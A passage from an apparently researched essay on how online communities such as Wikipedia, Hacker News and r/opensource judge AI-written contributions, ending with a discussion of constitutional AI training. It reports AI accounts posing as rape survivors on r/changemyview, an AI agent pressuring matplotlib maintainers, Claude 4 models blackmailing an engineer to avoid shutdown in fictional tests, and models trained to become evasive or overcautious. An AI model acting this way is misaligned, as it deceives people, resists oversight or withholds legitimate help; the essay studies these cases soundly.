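But they had learned at the same time that strangers had lied to them, profiled them and experimented on them without consent. Most members would surely also have been furious if the university had hired people to write the comments and pose as rape survivors. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the team was happy to help researchers who asked first, but objected to these ones because they had not asked and had manipulated members. The case is therefore good evidence for norms about honesty and lived experience, which also apply to people, but weaker evidence that members object to machines as such. To test that, researchers would need accounts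 that disclosed their use of AI and invented nothing.

The case also shows that human review may not be enough. A researcher who was checking for harm read every comment before it was posted and still approved the false identities. A person who reviews a model's text satisfies the norm of testimony only if they check that it is true and put their own name to it.

Lloyd and colleagues interviewed fifteen moderators in 2023, and the two from r/changemyview were among the least worried. One expected AI to make trolling easier but thought trolls were not that hard to spot.

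### The same message under a different label

Experiments on emotional support come closer to isolating the effect of the speaker, because researchers can keep the message the same and change only what people believe about its source. In a study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact*, people described a situation they were dealing with and received a reply. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI, regardless of who had written it.

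*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) found the same effect of labels across nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. AI wrote all the replies, but people rated them as more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed care or shared the person's feelings, not those that showed an understanding of the situation. This suggests that the effect isn't just prejudice against machines, which should have lowered ratings of both kinds about equally. Ratings also fell when people suspected that a human had used AI to help write the reply.

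*PeerPen* (2026), a newer study, built and tested a tool that drafts or revises comments for mental health forums. Volunteers who write such comments used it on a copy of Reddit and rated the finished comments about 4.6 out of 5 for empathy. Several nevertheless said they would not use the tool to answer someone in crisis, however good it was. One thought that someone who posted about suicide and learned that a reply came from an AI might feel worse than if nobody had replied, because the writer "can't even be bothered to sit down and write out a comment".

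These volunteers were imagining how a recipient would feel, so their remarks are weaker evidence than the experiments. They also predicted that once people knew such a tool existed, they would start to doubt comments written without it. The researchers call this *authorship spillover*. In 2023, a moderator of a political subreddit told Lloyd and colleagues that members were already accusing each other of using AI. If this suspicion is common, the harm to membership doesn't depend on the quality, or even the number, of the machine's comments.

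### Whether it is a fallacy to judge a contribution by its origin

The obvious objection to all these norms is that they judge a contribution by its origin, which philosophers call the *genetic fallacy*. A valid proof is valid no matter who or what produced it. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article asked why it mattered that an AI had written the comments when the words had the effect. The agent at matplotlib likewise complained that open source should be about code, not identity.

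The usual reply is that the fallacy applies to arguments, because an argument gives readers everything they need to judge it. With testimony, readers have to take the speaker's word, so facts about the speaker are part of the evidence. Bayes' rule makes the difference precise. If *H* is a claim and *E* is somebody's report in its favor, then

odds of *H* after the report = odds of *H* before × P(*E* if *H* is true) / P(*E* if *H* is false)

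Suppose members of the radio forum think there is a 30 percent chance that a bad capacitor causes the hum in a certain radio. Then someone reports that replacing the capacitor cured the hum. If people who have worked on that radio are eight times as likely to post this when the capacitor is the cause as when it isn't, the odds rise from 3:7 to 24:7, a probability of about 77 percent. If a language model would have written the same post whether or not the capacitor was the cause, the probability stays at 30 percent. Members who believe the person and ignore the language model are therefore reasoning correctly, even though both posts contain the same words.

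But the reply proves less than its supporters may want. A model that has learned from thousands of repair records might be three times as likely to blame the capacitor when it is the cause as when it is not. Its post would then raise the chance that the capacitor is at fault to about 56 percent, and a better model might do better than most members. Because reliability is what counts here, and a machine can be reliable, members would commit a fallacy by ignoring a machine with a good record simply because it is a machine. They could still object to the words "I replaced", since no such repair happened.

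The objection is strongest for code. A reviewer can run code, read it and sometimes prove it correct, so who sent it should matter little to whether it works. The sender can still matter to whether a project wants the code, because somebody has to answer for it when it breaks a year later. A person who has checked a model's code can take on that duty, and most policies that require a human in the loop require little more. Membership in the community is a separate reason to consider who sent the code, and it applies only to some tasks. It justified keeping a beginner's issue for beginners, but it would be a poor reason to refuse a fix for a serious security flaw.

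Advice mixes claims that readers can test with testimony from experience. Readers can test "Measure the voltage across the capacitor, and replace it if the reading is low," so its source hardly matters. "This worked for me" is testimony, and so is most advice about coming off a medication or choosing a care home, where people can't safely try several answers and see which works. In such cases, a machine that is openly identified as one and has a good record could help by summarizing what is known. It could not replace a person who has had the experience, and a forum that exists to collect such accounts has a good reason to keep machines out of the replies.

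The objection mostly doesn't apply to condolences, because a message of sympathy isn't meant to prove anything. People value it because somebody thought of them. They don't necessarily need the words to be the sender's own, since they accept printed cards with verses written by a stranger. Someone who reads a post about a death, wants to help and uses a model to find the words is doing something similar. Several of the volunteers who tried PeerPen felt that a comment was still theirs if they had written a first version themselves.

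A reply that a machine sends on its own is harder to defend as condolence, because nobody has thought of the bereaved person. Yin, Jia and Wakslak's results suggest that it may still comfort them. On a forum where many posts get no answer, some members might prefer a clearly labelled machine reply to silence. The volunteer who thought it would be worse than silence was guessing what those members would want.

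## Whether the unwritten norm was discovered or invented

When a forum turns away a clearly labelled machine, its members may be applying an expectation they have always had, or they may have made one up when the machine arrived. The argument from refusal depends on which it was. Its third premise is that the members' rejection is neither a mistake nor mere prejudice, and its fourth is that an unstated standard best explains the rejection. A standard that members invented after refusing the machine can't explain why they refused it.

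Institutions have previously invented standards to keep people out. In the early 1920s, Harvard admitted students mainly by examination, and many Jewish applicants did well. Harvard's president, A. Lawrence Lowell, wanted fewer Jewish students. By 1926, the college was giving much more weight to "character", as the sociologist Jerome Karabel recounts in *The Chosen* (2005). An admissions officer could have claimed that character had always mattered and that the written requirements had left it out.

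The *prejudice objection* is that communities are now doing the same to machines. On this view, rules about good writing kept machines out until they could write well, and then members began to say they had always cared about something else.

The comparison is imperfect because Harvard wronged the applicants it turned away, while nobody knows whether a language model can be wronged. But a rule against machines also affects people who need a machine's help to write and people whose writing moderators mistake for a machine's. The objection would matter for their sake even if models had no interests.

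### Why past decisions can't settle it

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) gives a reason to doubt that looking at what a community accepted and refused in the past can answer the objection. A teacher trains a pupil to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. The pupil gets everything right up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004 and 1,008. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he is going on in the same way. Any finite list of answers fits many rules, and the pupil's answers up to 1,000 fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1,000 and then add 4".

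In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke turned this into a more radical argument. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57, and define an operation called "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

When she is asked for 68 plus 57, she says 125. A sceptic replies that if she has always meant quus by "plus", she should say 5. Her past answers can't prove the sceptic wrong, because they are correct for both operations. Any instructions she once gave herself, such as "count the two heaps together", can't either, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. She is inclined to say 125, but people are also inclined to make mistakes, so an inclination doesn't show what she ought to say. The sceptic concludes that no fact about her determines which operation she meant.

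The radio forum's moderators have the same problem. Before chatbots, people wrote nearly all of the forum's posts. The moderators' decisions from that time therefore fit both "accept any post that is civil and on topic" and "accept any post that is civil, on topic and written by a person". The forum may never have had a rule against machines and may never have agreed to accept them, but neither fact would settle what the norm was.

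Kripke's own answer relies on the community. People say that someone means addition if her answers agree with everyone else's, and they correct a child who says 5. Other philosophers, including Gordon Baker, Peter Hacker and John McDowell, thought that he had misread Wittgenstein and that the sceptic's problem should never have arisen. They pointed to a passage in which Wittgenstein says that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this by what they call following the rule or breaking it. On either reading, training and shared practice make the pupil who writes 1,004 wrong, and people who have learned arithmetic can see the mistake without conferring.

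One way to tell whether the norm already existed is to look at how members reacted to the first machines. If competent members independently rejected the same post for the same reason, their practice probably already covered it, but it probably didn't if they argued for months and then voted. Members' reasons also matter, because agreement alone can't settle the question. Members of a bigoted club would also agree at once, and if a norm required whatever most members said it did, a community could never misapply its own norms.

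### Finding law and making it

Legal philosophers have argued over what judges do when no rule settles a case. In 1882, sixteen-year-old Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather, who had left him most of his property but might have changed the will. New York's law on wills made no exception for murderers, but in *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889) the state's highest court refused to let Elmer inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong.

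Ronald Dworkin used this case against Hart in *The Model of Rules* (1967), arguing that the law contains principles as well as rules. A rule either applies or doesn't, while a principle has weight, and judges have to balance it against others. Principles can therefore decide a case that the rules don't settle. On this view, Palmer's relatives had a right to the property before the court ruled, and the judges discovered that right.

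Hart thought that in a hard case, such as whether a toy car breaks a ban on vehicles in the park, the existing law leaves more than one answer open and the judge has to make new law. In a postscript published in 1994, after his death, he conceded that he had said too little about principles, but maintained that principles also leave some cases open. Dworkin objected that a judge who makes new law penalizes the loser for breaking a duty that didn't exist at the time. Hart replied that if the law was really unsettled, the loser had no firm expectation for the court to upset.

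The agent at matplotlib made a complaint much like Dworkin's when it accused the maintainers of gatekeeping. But Dworkin might have defended the maintainers, since they could say the refusal followed from their existing commitment to teaching beginners. Hart would more likely say that they made a choice and should admit it.

A newly invented norm can still be a good one. Cinemas had no rule about mobile phones before people carried them, but few people would call the rule a prejudice because it is new. A club that has excluded women for a century has a bad norm despite its age. A new norm can therefore satisfy the third premise, which requires good reasons, but fail the fourth, which requires the standard to have existed already.

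### Four tests

There is no established method for telling the two apart. The four tests below are an original proposal:

- *Precedent*: did the community refuse people with the same trait before?
- *Prediction*: could a competent member have predicted the refusal from the rule's purpose?
- *Hidden origin*: does the objection survive when members don't know who or what produced the contribution?
- *Fit*: does the new rule track the reason given for it?

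Precedent and prediction are evidence that a norm existed beforehand. Hidden origin and fit are mainly evidence about prejudice.

The tests give sensible results in the two historical cases. *Riggs v. Palmer* passes on precedent, because the US Supreme Court had said three years earlier that a murderer could not collect on the victim's life insurance. Harvard does badly on precedent, because it had admitted nearly anyone who passed its examinations. It does worse on fit, because it began asking applicants whether their family had changed its name, which helps to identify Jewish applicants but has nothing to do with character.

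Failing the hidden-origin test doesn't prove prejudice. Someone who wants a birthday letter from their daughter would object to an identical one if they found out a stranger had written it. A norm about who is speaking will always fail this test, so support for it has to come from the other tests.

### The rules communities wrote afterwards

Many communities have now written rules about AI. The largest count comes from Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024), in *AI Rules?*, who collected information on more than 300,000 subreddits. They could compare 227,737 of them at two dates:

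| | With an AI rule in July 2023 | With an AI rule in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All 227,737 subreddits | 1,348 (0.6%) | 2,808 (1.2%) |
| The largest 1 percent | 192 (8.4%) | 390 (17.1%) |

Most subreddits publish no rules. In a larger collection from November 2024, about 4 percent of subreddits with rules had one about AI. These figures are two years old, and the share with an AI rule is probably higher now.

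The doubling doesn't show whether communities discovered the norm or invented it. A community that had always expected people to write the posts would add a rule when machines started posting, and so would one that had just decided to exclude them.

Editors of English-language Wikipedia needed more than three years to agree on a general rule about text generated by large language models. A failed policy proposal would have allowed such text if an editor checked it and disclosed the model. In November 2025, editors adopted a short guideline against generating new articles from scratch, which Willison (2025) quoted in full. On 20 March 2026, they extended it to any use of a language model to generate or rewrite article content.

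Editors may still accept a model's suggested corrections to their own writing if they review them and the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate articles from other Wikipedias. Quartz reported a vote of 40 to 2, while Reporters' Lab described overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. The exact tally matters less than it would in an election, because Wikipedia's editors are supposed to decide such questions by consensus.

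Two discussion sites also changed their rules in 2026. In March, the moderators of Hacker News, a technology forum, banned comments generated or edited by AI. In July, the moderators of the EA Forum (2026), a site for the effective altruism movement, replaced a requirement to disclose generated text with automatic labels. A detector called Pangram now scores each post, which may be labelled "Partly", "Mostly" or "~Entirely" AI-written. The moderators had found that honest people disclosed uses that needed no disclosure, while others posted low-effort generated text and claimed to have substantially edited it.

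### Precedent and prediction

Wikipedia's guideline has good precedents. Long before it existed, editors removed claims that had no published source, whoever had written them. In a March 2023 debate on Wikipedia's *Village pump (policy)*, one editor pointed out that an existing rule about editing like a bot applied even to people who used no tools. Wikipedia's page on large language models describes an "informal social contract" under which editors put in enough effort that others needn't clean up after them.

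But Wikipedia had no old norm against articles just because a machine wrote them. In 2002, a bot started most of its articles on American towns by turning US census data into short entries. The precedents support a norm against unchecked text that makes work for other people, but not a norm against machines.

The evidence from other communities is thinner. The EA Forum's moderators note that their spam rules already covered people who generate thoughtful-looking replies to build a reputation. Lloyd and colleagues found that subreddits about celebrities tended to list AI images next to Photoshopped or low-resolution ones, which suggests that the moderators objected to poor or misleading pictures however they were made. Their data don't show whether the rules about Photoshop came first.

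Wikipedia's norm against machine text was only partly predictable. An editor in 2022 who knew that articles must rest on published sources could easily have predicted that others would reject invented references, but could hardly have predicted a ban that also covers accurate text, since editors in 2023 judged a ban too harsh. Their long disagreement looks like one of Hart's hard cases. Editors discovered that unsupported machine text was unwelcome, and later decided that sorting it from other machine text wasn't worth the effort.

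Moderators can also wrongly predict that members will accept something. On r/twinpeaks, a subreddit about a television series, they decided to allow AI art. According to 404 Media's *Pissed-off Fans Flooded the Twin Peaks Reddit With AI Slop*, members protested by filling the subreddit with generated pictures of the show's FBI agent and scripts written by ChatGPT. The moderators gave in after about two days and deleted the material. The protesters used the new permission to show what was wrong with it, much like workers who protest by following every regulation. At least the most active members expected the subreddit to keep AI art out, and the moderators had not realized this.

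### Hidden origin and fit

The maintainers in METR's study rejected about half of the AI code that passed its tests without knowing who or what had written it, so their objections did not depend on knowing its origin. Members of r/changemyview, by contrast, rewarded the Zurich researchers' comments until they learned where the comments came from.

As another experiment, a Hacker News user jokingly proposed training a model on the posts of dang, the moderator who explains most of the site's rules, and offering a service that would rewrite people's comments in dang's style. The user was fairly sure readers would prefer the results to the originals. Dang hoped they wouldn't, and guessed that readers would eventually learn to recognize the rewritten comments.

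In July 2026, dang said readers were developing "allergic sensitivities" to writing that sounds like a language model's, and that they put text in a "low-status bucket" once they suspect a model wrote it. He also saw a class distinction emerging between people who write with AI and people who don't. This is roughly what the prejudice objection would predict, because readers are reacting to a sign of the text's origin before judging its content.

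Other users thought "allergy" was unfair to readers. One had reviewed hundreds of AI-generated documents at work. When such a document contains a mistake, he can't tell whether the author misunderstood the subject or only missed the model's error, so he doesn't know what to explain. Someone answered that the author is responsible either way, which is true but doesn't help a reviewer whose job is to teach the author. Another user suggested asking an AI about an article, which might clear up a technical point but couldn't reveal why the author had ignored an alternative.

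The reviewer's reason is therefore a good one where readers and authors talk to each other, but weaker for an article whose author will never see the discussion. The Hacker News rule fits this difference fairly well, since it covers comments but not linked articles. If the moderators had been acting only on readers' dislike of machine prose, they would probably have covered both.

The ban on AI-edited comments fits its stated reason less well. dang explained that readers had been attacking people who only wanted ChatGPT to fix their grammar, and that the moderators wanted to protect these people, especially those worried about their English. But the rule restricts the people who were attacked and does nothing directly about their attackers. One user asked instead for a rule against calling other people's comments AI slop. That would fit the reason better, although it wouldn't stop readers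 from voting such comments down.

Wikipedia's guideline includes the reason for its ban, which is that generated text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). The two exceptions fit this reason, since both start from something a person has written, and a model that only corrects it has less opportunity to invent facts. The ban also covers generated text that doesn't violate those policies, but editors who can't check everything may reasonably prefer a broad rule.

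On the EA Forum, how well a label based on wording works depends on its purpose. The moderators complain of posts that look worth reading but contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, whereas Pangram detects generated wording. One member pointed out that somebody could copy an AI's faulty reasoning into their own words and escape detection, while a writer who had checked every claim and revised the text many times with a model would not. Another member replied that karma, the forum's voting score, could deal with bad arguments. He wanted to know whether he was talking to a person, and called their disagreement "almost axiomatic". The label suits his purpose much better than the moderators'.

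More than half of the 4,458 AI rules that Lloyd and colleagues sorted were outright bans, and about 18 percent required disclosure. Roughly 28 percent concerned low-quality content, which a total ban addresses imprecisely. But some rules fit their purpose very well. One subreddit collects photographs that accidentally look like scenes from Wes Anderson's films. It requires "real photos" because a generated picture can't resemble his films by accident.

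### r/opensource

The four tests are hardest to apply to a ban on r/opensource, Reddit's general forum for open-source software. On 24 October 2026, a moderator called Wolvereness banned projects that use AI, were made with it or are meant to work with it. *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026) lists the other conditions. A project must be at least a year old and have active maintenance, an existing community and "subjectively 3+" contributors. Anyone who asks for an exception after trying to post faces a permanent ban. People who don't speak English are told to "find a different community", because moderators can't distinguish AI-written posts from AI-translated ones.

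Under the contributor requirement, a package that one developer had maintained alone for nine years without using AI no longer qualified. The subreddit had long required an approved open-source licence, but there is no sign that moderators used to turn away established projects for having a single author. The requirement therefore lacks precedent.

The ban does no better on prediction. Another moderator, Dan Brown, learned of the changes from notifications. *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that he publicly disagreed with the changes, found no sign that the moderators had discussed them, and left the team on 26 October. More than a dozen commenters asked whether the subreddit had just banned Linux, since Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, uses AI in his work on it. Other members started rival subreddits. *Le subreddit r/opensource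 consacré aux projets open source bannit l'IA* reports accusations of xenophobia over the language rule.

A post's origin is an awkward test here because the moderators admit they can't see it. They refuse a translated post because it might be machine-generated, even if they would have welcomed the same information from a fluent speaker.

*Reddit Open Source Forum Bans AI And Demands Users Speak English* (Velasco, 2026) reports that the announcement described AI as "incongruent to this open source community". A minimum number of contributors has little to do with whether AI fits the community. That requirement excludes the nine-year-old package, while Wolvereness soon confirmed that Linux was still welcome.

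The conditions make more sense as an exhausted volunteer's attempt to reduce the number of decisions to make than as hatred of machines or foreigners. Wolvereness estimated that people sent the moderators about 20 requests for exceptions a day, and even Brown credited Wolvereness with doing most of the difficult moderation. A year of maintenance and a group of contributors are also hard to fake in a weekend, so they could replace the signal that a polished project used to give. But the workload doesn't justify shutting out people who could have asked a bilingual friend to translate.

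The ban is therefore poor evidence of an unwritten norm in the community. The moderators apparently hadn't discussed it even with each other, so it doesn't reflect a settled view. The revolt doesn't either, since people satisfied with a rule seldom write long comments about it. Wolvereness promised adjustments on 26 October, but the next day nobody yet knew what they would be.

### False accusations

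A rule against machine writing also creates a new way to accuse people. In the July discussion on Hacker News, the reviewer who had worked with AI-generated documents wrote a friendly reply to someone who disagreed with him, then said he had wasted it on a "clearly ai-written comment". The other user denied it. Nobody could prove it either way, and they stopped discussing the original subject.

Such accusations can become less reliable when a rule works. Suppose moderators catch 80 percent of machine-written posts and mistake 2 percent of human-written posts for machine text. If machines write 200 of a forum's 1,000 posts, the moderators make 160 correct accusations and 16 false ones, so about 9 percent are false. Suppose the rule then deters most people from posting machine text, so only 20 of the next 1,000 posts are machine-written. With the same error rates, the moderators now make 16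 correct accusations and about 20 false ones, so more than half are false.

Some writers are more likely than others to be falsely accused of using AI. Weixin Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Detectors have improved a great deal since then, and the EA Forum's moderators found Pangram "remarkably accurate", but human readers also suspect stiff or unusually correct English. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models warns that some editors naturally write like a language model and that style alone isn't enough evidence, and its field guide to signs of AI writing includes a similar caution.

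People who write in a second language also lose a useful tool under some of the rules but not others:

| Community | What someone with weak English may do |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Accept a model's corrections to their own text after reviewing them |
| Hacker News | Post their own English, mistakes included |
| EA Forum | Have a model correct the grammar, or redraft the post and accept a possible label |
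| r/opensource, as announced | Go elsewhere if they don't speak English |
| AerynOS | Have a model translate comments and bug reports into English |

AerynOS is an operating system based on Linux. Its developers ban generated text and code but exempt translation and may add exceptions for accessibility, according to a statement that Original-Syn quoted on another project's forum. Their ban shows that a project can be strict about machines without excluding people who need translation. The drawback is that a reviewer can't always tell a faithful translation from one in which the model has added something. Asking for the original text as well would be an easy way to check, and r/opensource could have tried it.

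A rule against AI editing can do more than inconvenience disabled users. One Hacker News user sometimes dictates comments when his health requires it, and has a model tidy them up. He argued that successful uses like this are invisible, so moderators who judge AI editing by the cases they notice will think it is worse than it is. dang said he wanted to protect disabled users from being punished for trying to improve their comments, and that the rule should be applied carefully. But people who obey the wording will stop using the tool without asking anyone, and careful application can't help them if moderators never see their comments.

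### Gaps in the new rules

The new rules are also vague. Wikipedia's guideline permits corrections but not rewriting, and the line between them is unclear. Reporters' Lab quoted it on 23 March as allowing "refinements" to an editor's own writing, but the version Boing Boing quoted four days later allows only "basic copyedits". If a model reorders three sentences to make a paragraph clearer, that is probably a refinement, but it is more than a basic copyedit.

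One Hacker News user asked whether getting a synonym from an AI makes a comment AI-edited. Another asked whether readers should flag generated articles, since dang planned to let people give that as a reason for flagging even though no rule prohibited such articles. Dang complained good-humouredly that the question went "straight to the fuzzy areas" and admitted that he didn't know. The EA Forum's moderators stopped requiring disclosure but still tell writers, in one example, to add a note if a model has redrafted their post. On r/opensource, Wolvereness said there was no "objective" way to apply the ban.

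The moderators of Hacker News leave such gaps on purpose. One of them, dang, called the site "a spirit-of-the-law place" and said that they resist making the rules precise. This lets them forgive a dictated comment that the wording forbids. It also leaves newcomers to guess what is allowed, which may be hardest for those with weak English. When a user suggested a guideline explaining that the guidelines are fuzzy, dang doubted that anyone would take it in. Wittgenstein would have added that people would still need to know how to apply the new guideline.

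The main worry at present is generated text that slips past the rules, but that will probably change as models improve. If models stop inventing references and misreporting sources, Wikipedia's ban will exclude more and more text that meets its content policies. Editors may still want to keep the ban, perhaps because they think people should write the encyclopedia, but they would then need a different reason from the one they published in March 2026.

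## What training on written principles teaches a model

Wikipedia's editors write guidelines for people, who can ask what a guideline means, argue about it and get it changed. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also writes guidelines, partly to train its models on them. *Constitutional training* means training a language model with feedback derived from a written document of principles. If a community's rules leave out much of what its members want, a model trained this way might learn the written rules well but miss the rest.

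### How constitutional training began

Developers used to rely mainly on people to compare pairs of answers, often tens of thousands of pairs, and nobody could summarize the judgements as a whole. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced many of these judgements with 16 written principles about avoiding harm. They hoped that a short list would let people see what a model was being trained to do. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), a legal study of the method, treats having a readable list of principles as one of the main differences between this method and other kinds of training.

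Suppose a member of the radio forum asks a model for a nasty reply to someone who recommended fitting a bigger fuse. The first stage of training has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer, such as "Only an idiot would fit a bigger fuse. You'll burn your house down."
2. It receives a principle asking what is harmful or offensive about the answer, and it writes a criticism, such as that the answer insults the reader.
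3. It rewrites the answer: "A bigger fuse may not blow before the wiring overheats, so it could start a fire."
4. The developers train a model on the request and the rewritten answer, without the criticism.

Bai and colleagues repeated the second and third steps four times for each of about 183,000 requests meant to provoke bad behavior, picking a principle at random each time.

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each request. A *feedback model* reads the conversation, both answers and one principle, and chooses between the answers. One principle asks which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Suppose one answer is the plain warning above, and the other begins "Thanks for the suggestion!" and says it might be worth being a little careful with bigger fuses. If the feedback model gives the friendlier answer a probability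 of 0.63 and the plainer one 0.07, the developers rescale these to 0.9 and 0.1.

The comparisons train a *preference model*, which gives each answer a score. If *t* is the score of the friendlier answer and *s* the score of the plainer one, training pushes the scores towards

P(friendlier answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(*s* − *t*))

For a probability of 0.9, the friendlier answer must score about 2.2 points higher. The developers then use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make the model write high-scoring answers more often.

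Both answers warn about the danger, so the difference in score comes from tone. Moderators of some subreddits tended to remove comments that hedged too much, and might well have preferred the plainer answer. Bai and colleagues limited this problem by using principles only to judge harmlessness. People still judged helpfulness, so a friendly but useless model would have lost points on ordinary questions.

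Crowdworkers judged models trained on written principles less harmful than models trained on human judgements of harm, and not much less helpful. But the models' criticisms of their own drafts were often inaccurate or overstated, and the largest models did about as well when they rewrote their drafts without criticizing them first. The models may therefore have used the principles less as rules to reason from than as reminders of behavior they could already recognize.

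The project also corrected an underspecified instruction. In earlier work at Anthropic, crowdworkers had picked answers for being harmless. Refusing to discuss a subject is harmless, so the models trained on their choices unintentionally became evasive. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers to prefer the answer that engaged with the request and explained any objection when two answers were equally harmless.

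### What the training signal leaves out

The feedback model evaluates one conversation at a time, and the preference model works from even less, because it scores each answer independently, as Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. If a model gives the same friendly warning about fuses in a thousand conversations and each scores 3, the total is 3,000, even though members of a forum would value the first warning and be tired of it by the thousandth.

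The score also doesn't depend on whether someone will post the answer under their own name or whether the forum had a bitter argument about fuses last year. A model could therefore score highly without learning how much a community can read, who it expects to speak or what its members have been through together. This is an inference from the method's design, and Bai and colleagues did not test it.

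Some of the researchers' observations support this. When they trained a model for too long, it began adding boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile requests. A person might welcome that sentence once, but its repetition is a fault that nobody can detect by scoring answers one at a time. However, the model also used a version of it when asked whether white people are superior, where even a single use was out of place, so poor judgment of individual answers could explain part of the problem.

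Later work at Anthropic suggests that what a model learns can extend beyond the situations its training covered, but doesn't always. When the company trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all the training against harmful behavior used conversations in which the model had no tools. The models then sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests where they acted as agents, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, largely blame this gap in the training. But they also greatly reduced the misbehavior by training on conversations in which the model only advised a user about an ethical dilemma.

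Developers can also put some of the missing information into the principles. In its current document for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the best policy for all of them. This gives a feedback model a reason to consider how many people might send a message, even though it still sees only one conversation. The model has also been trained on a lot of writing by online communities, so it may have learned something about their quarrels. The inference is therefore fairly safe for the signal used in 2022, but it doesn't show that current models have learned nothing about these matters.

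### One broad principle or many specific ones

A developer who wants to cover more situations can write more principles or broader ones. Kundu and colleagues compared the two approaches. They first wrote four principles for each of five worrying traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. They then wrote nine versions of a single idea, roughly that the model should do what is best for humanity.

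In one comparison, Kundu and colleagues kept the questions and the pairs of answers the same and changed only the principles. The preference model trained on the broad idea of the good of humanity recognized most of the worrying traits nearly as well as the one trained on specific principles. It did worst on answers that insisted on the AI's own identity, where it scored the harmless answer higher only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers suggest that this trait's connection to the good of humanity is less obvious.

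Broad principles also did well on ordinary harms such as abusive language, where they beat a preference model trained partly on human judgements of harm. But they were effective against the worrying traits only in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and not in one with 52 billion. This would make sense if readers need to supply most of the understanding required to apply a short principle. For example, a member of ten years could follow the rule "Do what is good for the forum" because they know the forum well, but the rule would give almost no guidance to someone who joined this morning.

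A capable model can still fill in the details of a broad principle in unexpected ways. When Kundu and colleagues asked their models whether they would say that "we should welcome immigrants", the models trained on the broad principle declined to express any opinion. They did the same on nearly every subject in the test, although no principle mentioned political neutrality. One of these models, trained without helpfulness data, became evasive after about 250 steps of reinforcement learning.

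This approach leaves the interpretation to the AI, which Kundu and colleagues call a "potentially huge problem." They expect the interpretation to vary by culture, language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI training with legal interpretation, adds that a model may favor the perspectives best represented in its training data, and that this is hard to notice before people start using the model.

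The experiment also didn't test a single idea in isolation. Even in the broadest version, the researchers generated nearly 98,000 questions designed to bring out worrying traits, so they steered what the model considered without dictating its answers.

### Claude's constitution and the Model Spec

Anthropic now relies mostly on explanation. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) compares the model to a senior professional whom an employer trusts to use judgement instead of following a rigid checklist. It also contains a few firm rules, called hard constraints, such as a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons. It gives reasons for these too, because Anthropic wants Claude to understand them and ideally agree.

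According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Anthropic uses the constitution both to generate training material for the model and to rank answers.

A document that relies on judgement can still be long and specific. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* points out that many parts of the constitution offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, but that it also defines terms, ranks priorities and works through examples.

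The treatment of tone has changed since 2022. In an interview for Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, said that telling people things that are hard to hear shouldn't be harsh or mean, and described it as a way of showing care for the person. By that standard, the plain warning about the fuse is probably the better answer. It insults nobody, and the thanks and hedging in the other answer make a fire sound less likely. A principle based only on politeness would favor the other answer.

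OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) devotes more space to who may instruct the model. It sets out a *chain of command* for resolving conflicts, in which OpenAI's instructions come first, then those of the developer who built the product, then those of the user. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, most of the document consists of defaults that developers and users can override, so a user who wants blunt answers can ask for them.

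The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec says that the public version may leave out some details and that OpenAI's models don't yet fully reflect it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, generally approved of an earlier edition in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, but complained that its examples often describe the most convenient version of a case. If he is right, the examples help less with the harder cases, where readers most need them.

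OpenAI has also trained its models to reason from written policies, a method that Melody Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024 as *deliberative alignment*. A model first receives a request with the relevant policy and works out an answer by discussing what the policy requires. A second model, also given the policy, discards poor examples. The developers then train the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, but leave out the policy, so the model has to learn to recall it. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a judge that can read the policy scores the model's answers.

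In 2022, Bai and colleagues discarded the criticisms and trained only on the corrected answers. Deliberative alignment also trains on the reasoning, so a model can apply a policy to a request unlike any in its training. The model can also misread the policy, much as a person can. The final judge still scores individual answers, so the method does not by itself teach the model what happens when thousands of people post such answers.

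### Testing a specification for gaps

Even a model that reasons carefully from a document depends on what the document says. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for places where the written guidance contradicts itself or leaves the choice open.

The researchers started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that made it hard to satisfy both values in a pair. In one request, a user is about to address a company's board and wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve its IT costs. The researchers also wrote versions in which the user leaned strongly towards one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 requests.

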